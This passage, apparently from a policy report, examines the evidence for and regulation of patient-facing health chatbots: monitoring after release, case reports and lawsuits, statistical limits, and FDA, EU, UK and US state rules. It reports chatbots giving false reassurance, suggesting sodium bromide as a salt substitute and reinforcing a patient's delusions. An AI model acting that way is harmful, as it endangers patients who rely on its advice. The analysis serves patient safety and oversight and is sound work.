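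The guidelines date from before chatbots were in wide use, so a trial of patient-facing advice should report more than they require. It should state whether the chatbot could see medical records or remember earlier conversations, what participants saw on the screen, and how many of them used the chatbot. Researchers should also publish a sample of conversations with identifying details removed, including those that came before serious harm. If a participant died at home after asking about chest pain, the conversation could show whether the chatbot told them to call an ambulance.

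## Monitoring harm and model changes after release

A trial shows how one version of a chatbot affected the people who took part. After release, many more people use the chatbot, including people the researchers excluded, and the company keeps changing it. Some harms will therefore appear only after release, however good the trial was.

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms someone once in every 100,000 conversations. A trial of 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of including no such harm. Researchers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the harm even once, and they could easily dismiss a single case as bad luck. If the released chatbot had 10 million conversations a day, a realistic volume for a large company such as Microsoft, the harm would happen about 100 times a day.

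New groups of users bring other risks. The AMIE study excluded pregnant patients and the Limbic Care trial excluded people at risk of self-harm, but both groups will use a public chatbot. The right answer to a question can also change. A child with a fever and a rash is much more likely to have measles during an outbreak than before it, and a model trained on older text may lack information about the outbreak.

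A language model usually stays the same until its developer retrains or replaces it, although the American Hospital Association describes AI tools as continually updating themselves from new data, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The product around the model can change too. Crowell & Moring lists changes to the model's instructions, the way it looks up information, its safety limits and the screen the user sees. Many health products also run on another company's model, which that company can update without asking the product's developer.

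### Harms without a count or a denominator

Companies seldom know how many people their chatbots' advice has harmed. Unlike a family doctor, who usually finds out when a patient dies, a chatbot company usually sees only that the user has stopped writing, which also happens when someone recovers.

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers also need to know how many people received the same kind of advice. OpenAI publishes the total number of people who ask ChatGPT about health, but not how many ask about stopping a seizure drug. Ten people harmed after asking that question would indicate a very small risk if 10 million had asked it, but an alarming one if 200 had. Dividing by all 300 million people who ask about health each week would make almost any danger look negligible.

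Companies could learn more by having the chatbot message a random sample of users a few days later to ask whether they recovered and whether they saw a doctor, much as the Kenyan researchers did by phone. But people who are in hospital or have died won't reply, so companies would need another way to reach them or their families.

### Case reports, warnings and lawsuits

Without rates, most of what we know about harm comes from individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes the best-known one. A 60-year-old man who was worried about table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then spent three months replacing salt with sodium bromide bought online, and arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice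 from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

Bromide almost certainly made the man ill. Doctors have long known about bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century. The evidence linking his illness to ChatGPT is weaker because, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* points out, the doctors could not verify his conversation with it. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer included bromide, so his account is at least plausible.

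Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had excerpts from their patient's conversations in which the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. But substance use had set off the episode, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe another patient and write that it is unclear how far such reports reflect new illness or existing illness getting worse. People who are becoming psychotic may also talk to chatbots more, which would make the chatbot look responsible even if it had no effect.

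False reassurance can harm patients by delaying care. Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a patient who relied on a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT and got treatment late. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain, and it often warns of a stroke. People also ignore such warnings without consulting a chatbot, so we can't be sure that this patient would otherwise have gone to hospital sooner.

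ECRI, a US non-profit patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The list reflects its experts' judgement about what needs attention, not a count of injuries.

At least three lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026 allege serious harm:

- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications, gave him instructions on doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
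- A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was preventing her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

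A legal complaint gives only one side's account, but lawyers can demand the full conversations and medical records. A lawsuit may therefore eventually produce better evidence than a case report written without access to the chat.

One well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show developers how it happened, but it can't show how common the harm is or whether the chatbot hurts more people than it helps.

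### Clinicians reviewing sampled conversations

Clinicians can look for dangerous advice by reading a sample of real conversations, with users' permission. This shows what people ask and how the chatbot replies, including in long conversations that testers did not anticipate.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations works well for finding common faults, but it can take months to find a rare one. If one conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous advice, clinicians who read 1,000 a day will find a case about once every 100 days. At 10 million conversations a day, about 10,000 other cases will occur in that time.

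A screening program can make dangerous advice easier to find. Suppose it flags 1% of conversations, such as those that mention chest pain or drug doses, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones. One flagged conversation in 1,250 would then contain dangerous advice, and clinicians reading 1,000 of them a day would find a case on most days. But they would almost never find the other 20 dangerous conversations each day, which would be scattered among 9.9 million unflagged ones.

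The FDA is asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, according to Innolitics. Another language model could read every conversation, but it might miss the same problems the chatbot does, so clinicians would still have to check a sample of the conversations it marked safe.

Both kinds of reviewer see only the text. If a user takes a blood thinner but never mentions it, advice to take ibuprofen may look fine. A reviewer may notice that the chatbot should have asked about other drugs, but can't tell whether the user took the ibuprofen or what happened next.

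### Health records and adverse-event reports

Some users already let chatbots see their medical records. If they also agreed to follow-up, researchers could check how many went to hospital within, say, three days of reading a chatbot's advice that they could stay at home. This could reveal harm from advice that looked harmless to reviewers. The check would miss people whose records are incomplete or who died at home, and users who connect their records may differ from those who don't. Privacy and cybersecurity laws may also limit how companies share and store such data, according to Mondaq.

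A hospital admission after reassuring advice doesn't prove that the advice was wrong, since some illnesses get worse without warning. A company could compare versions more fairly by giving an update to a random half of its users first. If more of them needed emergency treatment than users of the old version, the update would probably be the cause. The comparison wouldn't show whether either version was better than web search.

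For rare harms, it may be easier to start with the patients. Researchers could ask people who reached hospital late with a heart attack whether they had consulted a chatbot, then ask the same of similar patients who came promptly. They would need a few hundred patients instead of millions of users. Patients who regret waiting may remember a chatbot's reassurance more readily than others, so researchers should ask to see the saved conversation.

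Adverse-event reports from patients, families or doctors are most useful for finding harms that nobody expected. Few testers would have thought to check whether a chatbot recommended sodium bromide as a salt substitute. The AI Incident Database, a public register that accepts voluntary reports, now has an entry for that case. But people will only report a harm if they suspect the chatbot, and the number of reports may rise after a news story even if the number of harms does not.

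Complaints may not reveal when a language model has harmed patients through false reassurance, because a patient may be pleased with the answer and have no reason to complain. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, industry groups argue that existing controls, including complaint handling, are enough. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, also favours existing quality systems. This may work for an endoscope, because a doctor can usually see when it fails.

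### Repeating the tests after an update

Developers can rerun their original tests whenever the product changes. They should compare the two versions case by case as well as by total score. Suppose the old version handled 285 of 300 emergencies correctly and the new one handles 277. A standard comparison of the two totals could not rule out chance. But if the update fixed 2 cases and broke 10, the evidence is stronger, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the update had made no difference. (A model's answers also vary between runs, so testers should run the old version again to see how many cases change without an update.)

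The case-by-case comparison also matters when the totals are equal. An update that corrects the answers to ten asthma cases but introduces errors in ten stroke cases leaves the score unchanged and endangers people with strokes.

Repeated tests catch only the faults they were designed to find. After the bromide case, a developer could add a question about replacing chloride and train the model to answer it safely, but the model might still suggest a different poison for a different purpose. Developers therefore need to keep adding new cases and leave some of them out of training.

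Testing the model alone is also not enough when the change is large. In the Oxford trial, such tests did not predict how well people would do with the chatbot, so a developer who replaces the model should repeat the test with lay users. Repeating a trial that measures patient outcomes for every update is impractical, so the developer has to argue that the new version is similar enough for the old result to apply. That argument gets weaker with each update.

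A developer that uses another company's model first has to know when that model has changed. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that the agency is asking how manufacturers could detect a supplier's updates. Innolitics recommends contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning tests every night, which could catch an unannounced update within a day if the tests covered whatever got worse. Under device law, manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance, but they still have to check that each change had the intended effect.

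### Limits that trigger withdrawal

A company should decide before release what results would make it withdraw the chatbot. Otherwise it will have to decide when it has millions of users to lose. Withdrawal could mean returning to an earlier version or blocking advice on only one subject, such as insulin doses.

The limit has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 emergency conversations a week, and one of them normally contains dangerous advice. The table shows the effects of different weekly limits.

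| Dangerous answers that trigger withdrawal | False alarms | Average time to detect a doubling | Average time to detect a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 4 a year | 3 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 4 or more | 1 a year | 7 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 5 or more | 1 every 5 years | 19 weeks | 1.8 weeks |

If a popular chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 2% involve an emergency, a doubling from 1 to 2 dangerous answers per 1,000 emergencies means 200 more dangerous answers a day, or nearly 10,000 in the seven weeks before the limit of four is reached. Reviewing 5,000 emergency conversations a week, with a limit of 11, would cut the delay to about two and a half weeks and still cause fewer than one false alarm a year.

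A limit on a harm works only if someone is measuring that harm. Going back to the previous version won't help if it has the same fault or the supplier no longer offers it. Someone outside the company should see the results and be able to require action, because the people who would have to withdraw the chatbot may also profit from it.

### Less evidence before release in return for more after it

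In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz points to earlier guidance in which the FDA said that data collected after release could settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but writes that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

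Innolitics, which helps companies get such devices through FDA review, has argued for the trade since 2024. It says a study before release tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its point about versions is good, since the model in the Kenyan trial was out of date by the time the results appeared. Monitoring also has far more data to work with. A chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day takes about 43 minutes to reach the 300,000 needed to see a 1-in-100,000 harm. And if the chatbot works, delaying its release hurts people who have no other source of advice.

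But those conversations reveal a harm only if someone finds out what happened to the users. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA's paper lists three possible parts of a monitoring programme: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for a decline in performance. All three mainly examine the chatbot's answers, as do Innolitics' nightly tests. A company that did only this monitoring, without a trial that measured patient outcomes, would be replacing level 5 evidence in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme with more level 2 evidence.

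Monitoring also usually lacks a control group. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO already lets some companies release products without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant is Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Limbic's app reduced symptoms no more than a digital workbook did, which nobody would have learned without a control group.

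It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, agrees that vendors should keep their products working well, but told MedTech Dive that this is "not always happening". The technology trade group CTA concedes that few established protocols cover who should monitor these tools or how.

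The FDA may not be able to enforce monitoring after release. It can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale, but according to the think tank Paragon Health Institute, the agency has said that this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Lenz thinks the proposed controls may need new legal powers. Bad results may also come too late to change much. US radiologists kept using computer-aided detection for years after a large study found little benefit.

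The trade is easier to defend if the company releases the chatbot gradually. A fault that causes harm in one conversation in 1,000 would harm about 10 people a day at 10,000 conversations a day, and 10,000 people a day at 10 million. While there are few users, the company could also phone people who had asked about urgent symptoms and find out how they were. It would then open the chatbot to more people only if existing users' health and the chatbot's answers both stayed within the limits it had set before release.

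## What regulators require today

The FDA can require evidence about a chatbot, before or after release, only if the chatbot is a medical device. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, and much less on how people use it. The same language model can therefore need a clinical study in one product and no evidence in another, even if users ask both the same questions.

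### How software becomes a device in the United States

US law defines a device partly by its purpose. The definition covers products whose makers intend them to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, according to the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020). To determine that intention, FDA officials can consider the product's label, advertisements, statements by the company's staff, and how the company designs and sells the product.

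A developer can work out where a product stands in four steps:

1. Decide whether the function has a medical purpose. A chatbot that explains what potassium does in the body has none, but one that tells a user to go to hospital because of their potassium level probably does.
2. Check whether Congress has excluded the function. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the definition, including software for administration, software for general wellness and some decision support for clinicians.
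3. If the function is still a device, check whether the FDA enforces the rules for it. The agency leaves some low-risk devices alone, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.
4. If the FDA does enforce them, find the right route to market, which depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

These steps apply to each function separately. If an app combines a general chatbot with an insulin calculator, the FDA can review the calculator, and any effect the chatbot has on it, without reviewing the rest of the app.

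### Why the decision-support exemption stops at clinicians

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings or recommendations. Under the 2016 law, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets, it is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
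- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A patient-facing product fails the third criterion no matter how accurate it is. The FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. In one of its examples, software can be exempt if it warns a clinician who is prescribing the heart drug digoxin that the patient's potassium is low. The software would be a device if it sent the same warning to the patient as advice.

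The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional can spot and reject a bad recommendation. The FDA therefore denies it to software whose recommendations even a professional would have too little time to check. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device, and Epic's sepsis model appears to fall into this category. A mealtime insulin calculator for patients is also a device, both because the user is not a professional and because the decision is urgent.

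Even trained users don't always make good use of the chance to check. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often ignored sound alerts.

A language model for doctors is not automatically exempt either. The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they developed the software, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The agency gives the example of a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It considers the program a device because it doesn't give clinicians the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. A chatbot that can't show where its recommendation came from would have the same problem.

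### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its policies on decision support and general wellness, and withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. It reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

The main change to decision support policy concerns software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device. It still fails the third criterion, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), but the FDA now intends not to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease for a clinician, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

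Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift, because many of the old policies remain. It changes almost nothing for patient-facing advice, since the new leniency covers only software for professionals.

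The wellness policy matters more to consumer products. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will not focus on wellness products that measure values such as blood glucose. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers who want to benefit from the policy to avoid features that imply diagnosis, thresholds or medical management. A chatbot that tells a user their glucose tends to rise after late dinners might qualify. If it also says the readings mean diabetes, or suggests a new dose of a drug, it is giving medical advice.

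Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) treats the withdrawal of the third document as part of the same deregulatory trend. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, also raises the possibility that the FDA was correcting an ill-advised policy. The document dated from 2017 and adopted a method from the IMDRF, the international forum of device regulators. Developers first had to show that the software's output is linked to the patient's condition, then that the software calculates the output correctly, and finally that the output is accurate and useful in the intended patients. The FDA's decision-support guidance of 29 January still lists the method among its existing policies and links to the IMDRF's copy. Developers can still follow it, but it is no longer clear how much weight FDA reviewers give it.

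### How a general chatbot can stay outside

The maker of a general chatbot can avoid device law by disclaiming any medical purpose, as OpenAI did when it stated that ChatGPT Health was not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA does not typically regulate general wellness information (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). If the agency accepts that a chatbot only provides information, the process ends at the first of the four steps and the developer does not have to give the FDA any evidence.

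A disclaimer doesn't bind the FDA. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness trackers, because it did not accept that Whoop's blood-pressure feature was only for wellness. It could similarly argue that a company intends its chatbot for triage if the company publicises cases in which someone went to hospital on the chatbot's advice. OpenAI publicised one such case, that of the woman whose mother lost her vision. But OpenAI could reply that people use ChatGPT for thousands of other purposes, and the FDA would have to decide that the dispute was worth having.

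The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some devices, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The policy covers software that takes a checklist of common symptoms and gives the user a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional. It also covers questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. Both are forms of triage, and lay users can act on the results. Many symptom checkers have therefore been able to reach the public without the FDA reviewing their accuracy.

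It is unclear whether a free conversation with a language model counts as a questionnaire. A tester can check every path through a fixed set of questions, but not every possible conversation. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* also says the agency focuses on device software that could endanger patients if it failed. A chatbot could do so by reassuring someone having a heart attack. The FDA's August discussion paper used advice about chest pain as an example of high-risk output. The agency could therefore decide not to extend the leniency to such chatbots.

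Regulating by intended use gives companies a poor incentive. A developer that runs a good trial would need the FDA's permission to advertise that its chatbot gets people with heart attacks to hospital sooner, because that is a medical claim. A competitor with no evidence can give the same advice under a disclaimer.

### What the three routes ask for

If a chatbot is a device and is not covered by enforcement discretion, its developer usually has to use one of three routes. The legal standards below come from FDA guidance on human factors, and DataGuidance summarises which products belong on each route.

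| Route | Products | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | The product is substantially equivalent to that device |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies |

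In a 510(k), the maker compares its product with an older device, the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ. If it does, the maker has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory or software tests are often enough. The maker does not have to show that patients do better with either device, so if the predicate had weak evidence of benefit, the new product can too.

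The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) describes a route for products that have no predicate but don't need full premarket approval. The FDA can attach special controls, such as a required type of test, which also apply to later products of the same kind. The first De Novo decision on a patient-facing triage chatbot would therefore affect what evidence its competitors need. If the FDA authorised the chatbot on written cases alone, competitors could use it as a predicate, but they would all have to run a test with lay users if the agency made one a special control.

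Premarket approval, the most demanding route, doesn't guarantee evidence about patient outcomes. The FDA's definition of effectiveness requires "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the intended patients. The agency has often accepted accuracy as such a result for diagnostic products. Computer-aided detection for mammography went through premarket approval in 1998, and later studies of everyday screening found little or no benefit.

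On any of the three routes, the FDA may want to know whether people can use the product safely. Its 2016 guidance on usability recommends testing critical tasks with at least 15 people from each group of users. Such a test is a good way to find a confusing screen, but even if all 15 people understood a chatbot's advice, the true rate of misunderstanding could be as high as 18%. A usability test therefore can't replace a trial like the one in Oxford.

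According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, makers test AI devices mostly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and the FDA has noted that these tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions.

### UpDoc, a narrow and supervised product

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model, through 510(k) K253281. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, a set of fixed rules that always gives the same output for the same input. A clinician supervises its use.

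This design makes the evidence much easier to produce. The developer can check the rules against the medical protocol they came from and test them at every threshold. The language model still has to collect the right facts and explain the result, so it can still cause harm. Suppose a patient using such a product reports a blood pressure of 115 and the model records 150. The rules would then give the correct output for the wrong number. Testers would have to measure how often this happened, and whether the supervising clinician noticed before the patient acted.

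UpDoc's clearance shows that a company can get a language-model product through the ordinary device process if it limits what the model decides. It is a poor precedent for a chatbot that answers questions about any symptom and works out its own advice. Because a 510(k) clearance is based on equivalence to an older device, it doesn't on its own show that UpDoc improves patients' health.

MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical devices on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc seems to be an exception, although a company can have clearance for a product before selling it. Either way, regulated products that use generative AI are very rare compared with the unregulated chatbots people already use.

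### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The discussion paper with the FDA's two-axis risk grid also outlines how the agency might test generative AI before release. The paper is not guidance, or even draft guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The FDA asks the public 26 questions in the paper.

The FDA's central idea is to assess a device's competence somewhat like a doctor's. Doctors take exams and work under supervision before they practise alone, but nobody tests them on every patient they might meet. The FDA reasons that nobody can test a chatbot on every possible conversation either, so it would start with benchmarks and then require what it calls clinical confirmation, with more of both for riskier products.

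Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. The FDA would choose among them according to the product's intended use and risk.

| Area | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates as symptoms get worse, and whether it overreacts |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation leads it astray, and whether it refuses too much |
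| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
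| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear language, empathy, and whether users trust it too much |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Action | Acting safely | Recognising failures in its tools, and asking a person before doing anything irreversible |

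The list covers many of the weaknesses that researchers have found in tests without patients. One is the failure to ask for missing facts, which an exam on medical knowledge would not reveal. The FDA would also test the finished product instead of the underlying model, which is sensible because products did worse than their models in the NOHARM study.

But the paper doesn't settle what counts as a pass. Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how developers should define the requirements that pass marks would be based on, and argues that this question should come first. A chatbot should at least have to pass each safety element separately. Otherwise empathy and clear language could make up for missed emergencies, as they can on a points-based rubric.

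Innolitics reports that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would test every developer's product on the same questions. This would make products much easier to compare, but would also increase the damage if the questions leaked into training data. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test data. They could keep some cases private, as the NOHARM researchers did. The FDA also suggests that whoever grades the answers should be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model.

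A benchmark for a chatbot needs far more cases than an exam for a doctor. A doctor who recognises a stroke, meningitis and a severe allergic reaction will probably recognise a severe asthma attack too, so examiners can learn a lot from a few cases. ChatGPT Health triaged the first three correctly every time but usually under-triaged the asthma attack.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA recognises that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real clinical use. It lists five ways to assess this, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure to the device. The last column shows the highest level of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme that a patient-facing chatbot could reach with each method.

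| Form | How it works | Highest level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | The device answers real questions or cases from earlier patients | 2 (accuracy) |
| Shadow deployment | It runs on live cases, with its output hidden from care | 2 |
| Standardised patients | It talks to trained actors | 2 |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | 2 |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow people who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial | 3 to 5, depending on what they measure |

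The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. This is reasonable for some products, such as one that drafts a message for a nurse to check. But for a chatbot that advises patients directly, stopping at the fourth form would leave out the most important evidence. The first four forms might not reveal the problems that lay users had in the Oxford trial.

The FDA acknowledges that even prospective studies may be too small to measure traditional effectiveness outcomes, and asks how developers should choose the sample size. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty.

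Lenz also points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. The FDA could therefore ask for much of this evidence under existing procedures.

### Voluntary files on the underlying model

A company that builds a product on another company's model can't see the model's training data or design. The FDA is considering a voluntary system in which the model's developer would give this information to the agency in confidence. Product makers could then, with permission, refer to the information without seeing it.

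The FDA's list of possible contents includes the source of the training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. Information about the training data could help reviewers judge whether a benchmark had leaked into it. The commitment to announce updates would be even more useful to product makers.

The file would not count as approval of the model. Each product's maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA asks what would make a voluntary system work when model developers have little incentive to disclose anything. A company that sells its model for thousands of purposes may not think disclosure is worth the effort for a few medical customers.

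### After the comment period

The FDA stopped taking comments on the discussion paper on 19 October 2026. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, it received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice. On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) described the agency as planning to develop a policy, so the discussion paper had not yet led to new requirements.

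The competency approach may also face a legal challenge. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states license doctors, so an FDA test for chatbots overlaps more with the states' work the more it resembles a medical licence.

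### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also defines a device by its maker's intended purpose, so a general chatbot can similarly fall outside it. If software is a device, Rule 11 determines its class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

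Unlike US law, Rule 11 makes no exception for software whose recommendations a clinician can review. Products in Class IIa and above also need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the maker's evidence. A chatbot that its maker sells for triage of any symptom would therefore need an outside review in the EU, and would almost certainly fall into one of the higher classes.

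The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, which means collecting and assessing clinical data on the device's safety, performance and benefits. EU guidance for software still uses a three-part method much like the one the FDA withdrew in January. The data can come from the maker's own study, from published research or from an equivalent device, though Class III devices normally need their own clinical investigation. The maker must also keep collecting data after release.

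The EU requires the maker to show a clinical benefit, which in principle is more than accuracy. But the regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a maker may be able to meet the requirement with good diagnostic accuracy and an argument that better diagnosis helps patients. For a patient-facing chatbot, that argument doesn't account for the patient's part in the conversation.

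The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, as it must for most software under Rule 11. The maker has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties should make a product easier to inspect, but none requires a trial that measures patient outcomes.

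The Act as adopted applies these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it proposed changes to the device regulation that would put some software into lower classes, and under which most of the Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to medical devices. A developer should check the current text of both laws before planning a study around them.

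### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. Great Britain's rules date from 2002 and come from older EU directives, which were much more lenient on software. Many advice products fall into Class I, for which the maker declares that the product meets the rules and registers it without an outside review of the evidence. Babylon's symptom checker was in Class I. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes.

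In June 2025, stricter rules on monitoring medical devices after release came into force in Great Britain. The MHRA runs AI Airlock, a programme in which selected companies test their products with the regulator and learn what evidence it would want. The programme may help the agency write better rules, but it covers only a handful of products.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to buy, asks for much more evidence than the Class I rules do. Under its evidence standards for digital health technologies, a product that diagnoses, treats or guides care should have evidence of effectiveness from a study relevant to UK practice. NICE also expects the company to estimate what the product would cost the health service. These expectations correspond to levels 5 and 6 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, although NICE can accept measures other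 than patient outcomes.

The standards are not law. They influence companies that want the NHS to pay for their chatbots, but companies that offer chatbots directly to the public can ignore them. Patients who use a chatbot without a clinician involved may therefore be using the one with the least evidence behind it.

### California and Utah

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using titles, phrases or design features that imply that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed human professional. The state's licensing boards can enforce the ban, which could reduce misplaced trust. But the law does not require evidence that the advice is right, so a chatbot clearly identified as a machine can comply even if it tells someone having a heart attack to rest.

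Utah, by contrast, is letting a company automate part of a doctor's job. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The system can renew about 190 common drugs, but not riskier ones such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and then the system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself.

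The pilot is a good example of loosening supervision in steps, but even if doctors found no dangerous renewals in 250 checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The checks also come before the patient takes the drug, so they can't show what happens afterwards. Doctronic had reported that its system's treatment plans agreed with doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but IBM offered the same kind of evidence for Watson, and planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

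Renewing a drug that a patient already takes is safer than choosing a new one. The main danger is that something has changed, such as the patient's kidney function or another prescription, and the system doesn't detect it. Utah could learn much more by comparing later hospital admissions and missed doses among patients whose prescriptions the system renewed with those among similar patients whose doctors renewed them. Earlier renewals might well help people who would otherwise run out of medicine, and this comparison could show that too.

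### The rules against the six levels of evidence

The table compares what each regime usually requires before a patient-facing product is released. The levels are approximate because reviewers can ask for more when a product is risky.

| Regime | Evidence before release | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot outside device law | None under device law | None |
| US symptom checker under enforcement discretion | None that the FDA reviews | None |
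| US 510(k) | Equivalence to an older device | 1 to 2 |
| US De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 2, sometimes higher |
| US premarket approval | The same standard, normally with clinical studies | 2 for many diagnostic products, up to 5 for treatments |
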